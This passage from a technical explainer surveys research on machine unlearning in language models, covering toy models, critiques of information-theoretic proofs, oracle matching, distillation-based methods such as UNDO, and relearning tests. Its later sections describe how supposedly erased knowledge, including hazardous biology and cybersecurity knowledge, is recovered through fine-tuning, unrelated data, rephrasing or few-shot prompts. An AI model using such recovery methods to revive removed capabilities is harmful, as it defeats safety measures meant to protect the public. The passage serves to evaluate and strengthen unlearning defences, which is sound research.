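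They argue that B was unrelated to the other features, so its signal added noise to the reconstruction of those features, and training on the other outputs removed that noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the part of B's signal that disturbs the retained outputs decays, while any part that doesn't affect them stays unchanged.

A retain loss can thus favour a model that contains less of the forgotten content, even though the loss is computed from outputs alone. In the toy model it can't, because the retained questions have their own weights. In a real language model, probably only some of the forgotten content interferes with other answers, and only that part changes the retain loss. Even in the small network, the erasure was incomplete. A linear probe could no longer find B in the hidden numbers, but a more flexible one scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Samanta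 and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

### Scores below chance

The four toy models tie at a probability of 0.5. GA and NPO don't stop there, because both losses fall further if the right answer becomes less likely still. The toy model can oblige by turning its readout around. With $a = -3$ and the table intact, the right answer's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{6}} = 0.0025$$

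on every question. This model has all the answers and reliably gives the wrong one. Anyone can recover the facts by reversing what it replies, much as a student who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the material.

An erased model can't do this if yes and no are the only possible answers. It has no information about which questions have the answer yes, so whatever it replies, the right answers get an average probability of 0.5. NPO with $\beta = 1$ gives the reversed model a loss of 0.005, while no erased model can get below 0.69. Here the loss does separate the two, but in the wrong direction, so a developer who minimizes it is selecting for a model that kept the table.

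(GA's version of this is weaker, because GA averages the logarithm of the probability. An erased model that guesses with extreme confidence will be right half the time, but its wrong guesses can make the average logarithm as low as one likes.)

The argument is much weaker for a language model, which has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. If the toy model had a third answer, "I don't know", with a logit of 6 on every question, an emptied table would give the right answer a probability of $1/(2 + e^6)$, which is also about 0.0025. The erased model would match the reversed one because most of its probability would go to the third answer, even though it retains no knowledge. So a very low probability for the right answer isn't by itself a sign of retained knowledge.

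The two models still differ in how they divide the remaining probability. In the reversed model the wrong answer is 403 times as likely as the right one, and in the erased model they are equally likely. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, uses a similar measure called the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one. It then compares the distribution of these ratios with that of a retrained model, so a model can fail by favoring either the wrong answers or the right one too much. But the truth ratio is still calculated from output probabilities, and it is 1 for all four of the toy models that answer at chance.

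On TOFU, a retrained model doesn't score zero. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), retrained copies of Llama-2-7B gave the forget answers a probability of between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on the split. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.124 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.108 for Qwen3-4B on the 10 per cent split. Maini and colleagues define the measure as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so it isn't the chance of a right answer. A 30-token answer that scores 0.124 has a total probability below $10^{-27}$.

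Part of the score comes from general fluency, which lets a model predict many of the words in a sentence. But retrained models also get some of the facts right. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a TOFU model that had never been trained on the forget set often answered its questions correctly, including some that looked hard to guess. The paper suggests that this happens because the forgotten authors resemble the retained ones. Yes-or-no questions give a cleaner baseline, and *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats near-random answers to them as the expected behaviour of a model without the knowledge.

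Several methods score lower than the retrained model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference scored 0.063 on Llama-3.2-3B. AltPO, which trains towards alternative answers, scored 0.095 on that model and 0.053 on Qwen3-4B. Yu and colleagues treat lower scores as better even below the retrained model's score, a practice Yoon and colleagues object to.

Yu and colleagues' own method shows how misleading a low probability can be. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the probability of the forget answers to 0.059, about half the figure for a retrained model that never saw the data. But its extraction strength was 0.47, against 0.09 for the retrained model, which means the model can still finish many of the answers once someone starts them.

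### A proof with one added vector

Two recent papers turn the idea that equal outputs can hide different contents into theorems. The simpler one is in *Erased, but Not Gone*, which studies image classifiers. Its proof starts from a retrained model. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each class. If there is a vector $z_0$, other than zero, with $W z_0 = 0$, then adding it to a hidden state doesn't change the scores:

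$$W(h + z_0) = W h$$

A second model can therefore add $z_0$ to the hidden state of every image in the forget set and change nothing else. The two models give identical outputs on all the data, but their hidden states on the forget set differ. A classifier with few classes has many vectors like $z_0$. A ResNet-18, one of the networks in the paper, has 512 numbers in its last hidden state, so with ten classes there are at least 502 independent directions that don't affect the last layer's output.

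The theorem shows that a model can match the retrained model's outputs and still differ from it inside. The paper calls this result modest, and it does prove less than it may seem to, because every forget image gets the same $z_0$. Someone who reads the hidden states can tell that an image belongs to the forget set, which may matter for privacy, but learns nothing about what the model once knew of it. In the toy model, this corresponds to emptying the table of answers and labelling all 100 questions as forgotten.

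We can fix this by adding $s z_0$ instead of $z_0$, where $s$ is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. This gives the toy model with its readout disconnected. The outputs are the same as before, but the hidden state now contains the answer to every question.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to prove the stronger claim for language models. Their theorem uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. It is zero if $B$ provides no information about $A$.

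Let $C$ be the prompt together with the tokens written so far, $R = f(C)$ the last hidden state, and $Z$ the next token, which the model draws from the softmax of $WR + b$ (here $b$ is a vector of constants, not the blocker). Let $S$ be the content of the reference answer, such as the language an author writes in. Let $v$ be a unit vector. Moving $R$ along $v$ changes the logits by a multiple of $Wv$. If all entries of $Wv$ are equal, every logit shifts by the same amount and the output probabilities stay the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues call $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if every entry of $Wv$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a single constant. In the toy model, the direction of $h$ has $\varepsilon = 3$ before unlearning and $\varepsilon = 0$ once the readout is cut or blocked.

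Next they split the hidden state into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average hidden state, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for prompts whose answer has the content $S$. The rest of the movement along $v$ is $\zeta$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $C$ and $S$. The theorem then gives two bounds:

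$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of spread that equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. The first bound treats the position along $v$ as a signal with added noise, and the hidden state contains at least as much information as that noisy signal. The second bound follows from a limit on how much the next-token probabilities can change when the logits change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the movement along $v$.

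For example, let $\mu_S$ be normally distributed with variance 15, and let $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The hidden state then contains at least 2 bits of information about the answer, while the next token reveals at most about 0.002 bits. The 2-bit lower bound doesn't depend on $W$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that a model can have no leakage at the output and any amount in its hidden state.

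A language model may not have any directions in its hidden state that leave the logits unchanged. A ten-class classifier with more than ten hidden numbers must have them, but a language model has far more tokens than hidden numbers. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in its last hidden state. An output matrix $W$ of that shape usually has no such direction, in which case someone with all the logits can solve for the hidden state. Training could create one by changing $W$, but this would somewhat worsen every retained answer that uses that direction.

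More plausibly, $\varepsilon$ is small but not zero, and the information reaches the output as tiny differences in probability. Samanta and colleagues saw something like this when they gave their network a smoother output function. Suppression shrank the output for B from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still separated inputs with B from those without it as well as before.

Two models can more plausibly produce identical outputs if the content sits earlier in the network, where later layers can discard it before it reaches the last hidden state, as happens with the closed gate. Most forget losses can also be equal when the outputs differ. GA and NPO use only the probability of the reference token at each position, so two models can give different probabilities to every other token and still get the same forget loss.

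### Noise that cannot be there

The theorem's assumption about noise contradicts its set-up. The hidden state $R$ is a fixed function of $C$, so the same prompt always gives the same hidden state, and $\zeta$ can be calculated exactly from $C$ and $S$. But the theorem also requires $\zeta$ to be independent of $C$ and $S$. Both can be true only if $\zeta$ is a constant, which would make its variance $\tau^2$ zero. The theorem divides by $\tau^2$, so $\tau^2$ must be positive.

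The assumption about $\xi$ has the same problem. If $\xi$ is constant, the hidden states of all prompts lie on a single straight line, and such a model could hardly do anything.

One could rescue the theorem by adding real randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons, but developers normally turn dropout off when they use a model. One could also let $C$ stand for the meaning of the question and treat its exact wording as the noise. The hidden state would then no longer be a function of $C$, but the wording would need to have the same effect on the hidden state whatever the question is about, which seems unlikely.

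The lower bound is also uninformative for a finite list of facts, because entropy power is zero for any quantity that takes only a finite number of values. In the toy model with a cut readout, $\mu_S$ is either +1 or −1, so the theorem guarantees only "at least 0 bits", although the hidden value contains the whole answer. The 400 questions in TOFU's 10 per cent split are also a finite list. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat $S$ as a point in a continuous space, which avoids the problem only if the range of questions is also continuous.

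None of this affects the claim that the theorem was meant to support, because the toy model establishes that claim without noise or information theory.

### When the prompt already determines the answer

Even without the noise, mutual information would still be a poor measure of knowledge here, because the question determines the answer. In the theorem's upper bound, $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is the information the next token adds about the answer once the prompt is known. The model draws that token using only the prompt, so this quantity is zero for every model with $R = f(C)$. It is already zero for the original toy model, which gives the right answer with a probability of 0.9975, so a value of zero after unlearning can't show that unlearning worked.

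The hidden state has the opposite problem, because the lower bound concerns $I(S;R)$, which isn't conditioned on the prompt. A language model's hidden state usually makes clear which question it is processing. When it does, it also determines the answer for anyone who has an answer key, so $I(S;R)$ is as high as possible for the original model, a suppressed model, and a retrained model that has never seen the facts.

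The theorem compares one quantity that tends to be high for all models with another that is zero for all models. Treating both quantities the same way would help somewhat. In the toy model, where $h$ contains no label for the question, $I(S;h)$ is 1 bit when the readout is cut and 0 when the table is emptied, while $I(S;Z)$ is 0 in both cases. The difference in $I(S;h)$ disappears if the hidden state also identifies the question.

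Yu and colleagues' definition of what a model retains has the same weakness. They define internal identifiability as the best score that any recovery function in a chosen family can reach when turning hidden states back into the forgotten answers. If the family includes every function, one of them already contains the answers, so a retrained model gets a perfect score. The definition is useful only if the family excludes such functions.

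Testing a reader on facts it hasn't seen is a practical way to do that. Suppose someone trains a probe on 80 of the toy model's questions and tests it on the other 20, and the probe sees both $h$ and a label that identifies each question. If the table has been emptied, the probe can memorise the 80 answers by their labels, but it will get only about half of the new questions right. With the readout cut, it can learn that a positive $h$ means yes and get all 20 right, which guessing would achieve about once in a million attempts. Since the probe wasn't trained on those 20 questions, the answers can only have come from the model.

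Reisizadeh and colleagues set up their probes this way, training on 80 per cent of the forget questions and testing on the other 20 per cent. They also build a training objective from such readers. Their experiments therefore avoid the theorem's second problem, and one can accept the experiments without accepting the theorem.

Unlike coin flips, real facts are often related. TOFU's 10 per cent split has 20 questions on each of 20 authors. A random split by question would put about 16 of each author's questions in the training part, and a probe that has learned where an author was born can often guess what language the author writes in. Splitting by author would prevent this, and the usual control of running the same probe on a retrained model would measure any guessing that remains.

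A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong point in the model. With the gate closed, $h$ is 0 on every question, so a probe on $h$ does no better than it would if the table had been emptied. The probe would have to read the entries before they reach the gate.

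## Copying the outputs of a model that never saw the data

The usual forget losses push a model towards outputs that a model retrained without the data wouldn't give, such as refusals or equal probabilities for all tokens. The retrained model answers questions about that data as it would any others on an unfamiliar subject. Perhaps the usual losses fail to erase knowledge because they use the wrong target, and training a model to copy the retrained model's outputs would remove the knowledge permanently.

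### Equal losses, different outputs

The crudest way to imitate a retrained model is to stop unlearning when the loss on the forget set reaches the retrained model's value. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, tested how much this achieves. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits on 4,000 images from the MNIST dataset, then made it forget 200 of them, chosen at random. For each unlearning method, they tuned the weight of the forget loss until the network's ordinary training loss on those 200 images came within 10 per cent of the retrained model's. These are averages over ten runs:

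| Method | Loss on forgotten images | Forgotten images classified correctly | KL divergence from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.171 | 95.8% | 0.075 |
| Gradient difference | 0.172 | 96.1% | 0.057 |
| NPO | 0.174 | 95.9% | 0.054 |
| SimNPO | 0.176 | 90.4% | 0.053 |
| IMU (GA with a separate weight for each image) | 0.178 | 97.2% | 0.106 |
| Retrained model | 0.173 | 94.0% | 0 |

SimNPO and IMU had almost the same loss as the retrained model, but SimNPO got fewer of the forgotten images right and IMU got more. This can happen because the loss is an average. If a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.4 on another, its average loss is the same as with 0.6 on both, but it may misclassify the second image. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong digits.

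In a separate comparison, the network had to forget every image of one digit. Four methods ended with a loss of about 4.4 on those images and classified none of them correctly, but the typical gap between their logits and those of the retrained model ranged from 0.009 to 0.509.

SimNPO had the smallest gap, but this is little evidence in its favour. Its weight had dropped to about 0.0001, which left almost no forget loss, so the network was training mostly on the retain set. Zhao and colleagues had made their reference model in nearly the same way, by training the original model for another 500 steps on retained images alone. The reference was therefore not strictly a retrained model, because its starting weights had been trained on the forget set. In the table's experiment, a similar reference got 94.0 per cent of the forgotten images right but only 90.7 per cent of new test images, so it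 may have kept some memory of the forgotten ones. The main finding still holds, because the methods also differ from one another. A single loss value does not determine a model's outputs, let alone what the model stores.

### The retrained model's outputs as a target

A developer could aim for a specific loss on each forgotten example instead of an average. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the target for each example is the loss a retrained model would have on it. For some examples, this is barely higher than the original model's loss, because similar examples remain in the training data. Unlearning methods don't have these targets. In a test of one method, SCRUB, the loss on many images reached the retrained model's level at different times and then overshot it as training continued.

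Their remedy, oracle matching, is to train on the retrained model's outputs directly. For a language model, let $Q_t$ be the retrained model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $P_t$ the distribution of the model in training. The loss, averaged over texts from both the forget set and the retain set, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)\Big]$$

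and its gradient for one text has the same form as those of the other losses:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^\top (P_t - Q_t)$$

The error at the output is now the difference between the two distributions. It reaches zero when they agree, so training has a natural place to stop and can't overshoot as GA does. But the distributions can agree whether the knowledge has been erased from the weights or only suppressed, so the toy model's closed gate would satisfy this loss just as its emptied table would.

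For image classifiers, Georgiev and colleagues used the squared difference between logits instead of a KL divergence. Their method used less than 5 per cent of the compute of full retraining to bring the outputs close to those of retrained models, including on images outside the training data. Retraining needed more than 60 per cent of a full run to match this on the forget set.

Of course, a developer who already has the retrained model has no use for a copy. Georgiev and colleagues therefore predict its outputs. They estimate how much each training example $i$ contributes to the output on an input $x$, call this $\beta_i(x)$, and subtract the contributions of the forget set $F$ from the original model's output $f(x)$:

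$$h(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

Training on these predictions worked nearly as well as training on the real outputs. However, estimating the contributions takes a lot of compute. One comparison used between 1,000 and 40,000 small models, each trained on a random part of the data. The estimates only have to be made once, because they can be reused for later deletion requests.

They conclude that a model with parameters close to the original's can behave almost like a retrained one. That is good for efficiency, but it is also what we would expect if the model had kept most of its knowledge and changed only its answers. Their measure of success can't rule this out because it compares outputs.

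### Two students with the same teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge could be recovered after oracle matching. They trained language models from scratch so that they could compare the results with a model that was actually retrained without the data.

In the first experiment, the model had to keep English and forget Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The retrained model had the same architecture and trained only on the English. In the second experiment, a model with 300 million parameters had to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division. Its training data mixed ordinary English text with equations and short word problems, such as how many children get a cookie if 24 cookies are shared out six at a time. The retrained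 model's data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). They used the retrained model as the teacher for two students, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students trained on the same data mixture, which included the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems, and the KL divergence from the teacher fell close to zero for both.

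Finally, they trained all three models for 500 steps on the forget data, mixed with ordinary English text in the arithmetic experiment. The 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens in the Korean experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They repeated the training at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, and at each checkpoint used the result from the rate that had recovered the most of the forgotten ability. This makes it harder for a model to look safe only because the attacker chose a bad learning rate.

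| Model | Starting weights | Training before the recovery test | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Random | Ordinary training without the forget data | Slow |
| Fresh student | Random | Copying the retrained model | Slow |
| Student from the original model | Trained on everything | Copying the retrained model | Fast |

The student from the original model relearned faster than the fresh student at every learning rate in both experiments. The fresh student relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. By the definition used here, the student from the original model had only suppressed the knowledge.

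The two students had the same architecture, teacher, data and loss, and ended with nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the student that started from the original weights must have recovered faster because something in those weights survived the copying. A bad target can't explain the faster recovery, because the retrained model is the best possible target for outputs. The copying can't have taught the forgotten material by accident either, since the fresh student trained on the same Korean text, copied the same probabilities and still relearned slowly.

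### How far the result reaches

That "something" may not all be knowledge of Korean. Unlike the fresh student, the student from the original model had been through a full round of training before the copying began. A network with more practice at language might learn any new language faster. One could test this with a third student that starts from a model trained for equally long on English and, say, Turkish. If it learned Korean slowly, general practice wouldn't explain the difference.

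Evidence from image classifiers makes this explanation less likely as a general account. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget individual training images. Accuracy on those images fell to around 50 per cent, about the same as for a classifier retrained without them. They then trained both kinds of classifier further on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. The unlearned classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten images returned to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained classifier's stayed at 50. General practice on other images can't supply the labels of particular images that the retrained classifier gets wrong, so the unlearned classifiers must still have stored those labels in their weights.

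The language models in the oracle-matching experiment were also small and weak. The original model's average loss on English text was 4.94, so it gave the right next token a typical probability of 0.7 per cent. A larger model might store knowledge differently, although there is no obvious reason why copying outputs would erase that knowledge more easily.

Lee and colleagues matched the outputs only on the kinds of text they used for training, which were web pages in one experiment and a mixture of web pages and sums in the other. Low divergence on that text doesn't guarantee that the student and the retrained model would respond alike to a request to translate a Korean poem. The divergence was also close to zero rather than exactly zero, and an average over billions of positions can hide a few rare tokens on which the student still shows some knowledge. The experiment therefore comes close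 to the theoretical case of two models with identical outputs on every prompt, but doesn't quite reach it.

It also concerns whole skills. Korean made up half of the original model's training data, and a model must adapt much of its machinery to learn the language. A list of facts about 20 invented authors takes up far less of a model, and may be easier to remove or harder to revive from a few examples.

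### Starting from fresh weights

Training a fresh student might remove knowledge in practice if a developer can find a teacher to replace the retrained model. Lee and colleagues' method, Unlearn-and-Distill, creates this teacher through ordinary unlearning, using a standard forget loss to suppress the knowledge. It then trains a new, randomly initialised model to copy the teacher's outputs.

The teachers were trained to forget with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the hidden states of forget texts in a random direction. In each case the new model relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model.

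The teacher's outputs were often quite unlike those of a retrained model. With entropy maximisation, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 of a model that spreads its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Training only on English would not train a model to spread its probability so evenly over Korean tokens. Yet Unlearn-and-Distill largely removed the knowledge despite this poor target, while oracle matching from the original weights left it recoverable even though its target was ideal. The starting weights seem to have mattered more than the target for resistance to relearning.

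Distillation works here for the same reason that an output loss can't detect suppression, which is that a network can contain knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. A student trained only on those outputs can't learn that knowledge, but it can if the teacher's suppression is incomplete. RMU on arithmetic was the weakest case. Its teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62 per cent. The teacher made with entropy maximisation scored 1.3 and 80 per cent on the same tasks. Even if a teacher never gives a right answer, small traces of the knowledge in its output probabilities could pass to the student.

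Developers hoped unlearning would let them avoid training a new model from scratch. But many already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for these developers, unlearning before distillation would add little to the cost.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

For developers who don't plan to train a new model, Lee and colleagues offer a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the suppressed model, then repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged one. If $\theta_{\text{sup}}$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random weights of the kind used to start a new network, the damaged copy is

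$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of each old weight that is removed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the copy is undamaged. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. The main comparisons used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so every weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and receives a little noise. The repair runs until the copy regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retained skills or has gone through the pretraining data once.

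More damage made the models more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with damage, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

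That saving is modest, but UNDO may save more on labelling. Retraining requires someone to find every relevant text in the training data, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of it, and its distillation step uses unlabelled text.

The size of the noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and, a little surprisingly, shrinking the weights without any noise also worked. With $\beta = 0$, the damage only multiplies every weight by $1-\alpha$, and anyone could reverse it by dividing by the same number. Shrinking therefore can't erase anything by itself. Whatever disappears must do so during the repair, as the weights move to new values that restore the retained skills but not necessarily the forgotten ones.

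The results were weaker on a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained themselves. They applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, as measured by WMDP. In tests with several kinds of relearning, UNDO made the model more resistant than entropy maximisation or RMU alone did. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods, including some designed to resist relearning, reached a similar balance between safety and general performance, so UNDO didn't have the clear lead it had in the small experiments.

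Lee and colleagues blame too little repair. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the small language model needed about 35 per cent of its original training data to recover. The same share of Gemma-2-2B's two trillion training tokens would be 700 billion, and they used 300 million. The MMLU scores after repair fit this explanation:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (no damage) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
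| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The last figure is what guessing among four options would give. The main Gemma experiments therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$, which had been too little damage to help much in the small arithmetic model. A company with the original training data and more compute might do better, but these experiments don't establish that UNDO would work at that scale.

### When the order of training matters

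Most developers have no retrained model to copy and cannot afford to train one. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no method can, in general, reproduce a retrained model's outputs using only the current model and the forget set, because the result depends on the order in which the current model learned its training data.

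Developers train large models in stages, for instance first on web text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour. Two models can go through the same stages in different orders and end with different weights. The developer of an unlearning method may not know the order used for a given model.

Yu, He and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with more parameters than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then both unlearn the same $k$ examples by GA. Let $X$ be the matrix of those examples' inputs, $\eta$ the step size and $\Delta_t$ the difference between the two models' parameters after $t$ steps. GA on a squared error changes the parameters by a linear function of their current values, and the part that doesn't depend on those values cancels in the difference:

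$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^t \Delta_0$$

Any initial difference in the directions of the forget examples therefore grows exponentially. If each step increases it by 10 per cent, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions on new data also diverge, so they can't both stay close to the predictions of one retrained model.

The two unlearned models should differ, because each order of training has its own retrained model as the target. But the distance between the two targets stays fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one unlearned model must eventually be far from its own target. The proof is weaker for the first few steps, where a careful developer would stop.

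Yu, He and colleagues address those early steps with experiments on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and their stage came first, second, third or fourth while the other three kept their order. Retraining without the refusals would therefore produce the same model in all four cases, apart from random variation, which removes the objection.

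After one pass of unlearning, the four versions differed widely. In the smallest Llama model, GA lowered the average log-probability of refusal phrases by 7.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by only 0.2 when it had learned them last. The version that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

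Before unlearning, some of the versions gave nearly the same probabilities as each other to the refusals and to the retained answers, but they still diverged within a few steps. Similarly, the two students in the oracle-matching experiment had matching outputs but responded differently to relearning. The outputs did not predict how a model would change under further training in either case.

Training order even affected how much the model forgot. In a smaller test, a Llama model learned two differently worded unsafe replies to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the unsafe replies by GA. Of six versions trained in different orders, four lost only the wording they had unlearned, and two lost both. Testing an unlearning method on one model could therefore mislead a developer about how it affects paraphrases in another.

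The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof covers GA in a linear model, and the experiments find the same pattern for NPO and SimNPO without a retain loss. Yu, He and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, which include most objectives in practical use, and methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training. The result also doesn't cover oracle matching, because the retrained model's outputs supply the information that the forget set lacks.

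### Whether removal can be cheap

Bruce Lee, who led the oracle-matching study, suspects that robust removal with little compute may be impossible. Lee thinks networks use the same weights for many skills, so removing one skill means rebuilding much of what it shares with the others, and more rebuilding takes more compute. If Lee is right, it may be a mistake to search for an algorithm that avoids this.

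The experiments show only that training small models from their original weights to copy outputs, even those of the best possible target, left two broad skills easy to recover. UNDO takes a lot of compute, but that doesn't show that removal has to, because UNDO damages every weight equally, including those unrelated to Korean. A method that could find the relevant weights might need far less repair.

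Results on other methods are mixed. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, examined whether a straight line between two models' weights passes through much worse models. Their results suggest that most approximate unlearning methods reach a different kind of solution from retraining. That fits Lee's view, but it describes existing methods and doesn't show what future ones could do.

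*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) kept the fine-tuned model and made its unlearned knowledge harder to recover through relearning. It did this by changing the less prominent directions in the model's hidden states as well as the prominent ones. Adding this to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, with little or no loss on MMLU. This is progress on Lee's problem, but it does not solve it.

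*SHRED* (2026) looks like a more direct counterexample because its method works through outputs, training a model towards its own predictions with lower scores for the tokens it should forget. To test it, the researchers took models that had unlearned TOFU's 10 per cent split and trained them for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions. They gave a retrained model the same 40 questions as a control. They found that SHRED resisted relearning.

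But 40 questions may be too weak a test. If SHRED blocks each fact separately, as the toy model does with a gate for every question, the other 360 answers could still be in the weights without this test revealing them.

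## What models keep after training on these losses

Most tests of models with good forget scores have recovered a large part of the forgotten content. Others have not, including some on models trained with the same losses. The result depends largely on how hard the researchers trained the model to forget and on what they count as retained knowledge.

### Testing facts left out of the recovery training

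A recovery test can teach a model the forgotten facts again instead of bringing back facts it still holds. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by never training on the facts they tested. They chose facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, they trained the model on four fifths and measured its accuracy on the rest. Likewise, in the toy model's recovery test, training on five facts brought back the other 95 only if the table still contained them.

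Their definition of removal also avoids a problem with the mutual information in Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem, where the prompt already determines the answer. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine many training runs in which the true answer, $Y$, differs, each followed by the same unlearning procedure $U$. Removal is complete if the final weights contain no information about $Y$:

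$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The answer now varies between training runs while the question stays the same, so the question can't give it away.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. They tested gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles hidden states and so isn't an output-likelihood loss. The main results cover only runs in which the model lost at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on retained questions. The facts came from pretraining and included dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After the unlearned models were trained on 628 facts, their accuracy on another 157 was at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same training.

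This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-choice questions and the unlearned model scored 53, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the unlearned model would have regained 80 per cent of the original's margin over guessing. Accuracy often returned even when Deeb and Roger trained without a retain loss, so the need to preserve other knowledge doesn't explain why so much survived.

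The results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on random birth years for invented people, then made it forget them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. This rate is relative to the original model's accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so accuracy on the held-out birth years must also have been below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2 per cent on the same test, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. By this test, gradient difference left the model with about as little knowledge of the birth years as if it had never been taught them.

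Deeb and Roger point out that their recovery test could miss knowledge hidden fact by fact, as in the toy model with a gate for every question. To check whether it detects selective hiding, they froze the second half of a model's layers while it learned a set of birthdays, so that the birthdays had to be stored in the first half. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference to make the model forget some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. The recovery test brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83 per cent, so it can detect at least some fairly selective suppression.

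Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining. However, the evidence includes only one dataset of facts added by fine-tuning.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on data unrelated to the unlearned topic. This almost completely restored performance after RMU and after LLMU, a method built around gradient ascent. Unrelated text can't teach a model about dangerous viruses, so re-teaching is a poor explanation for the recovery. They also found that rephrasing the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold without any further training.

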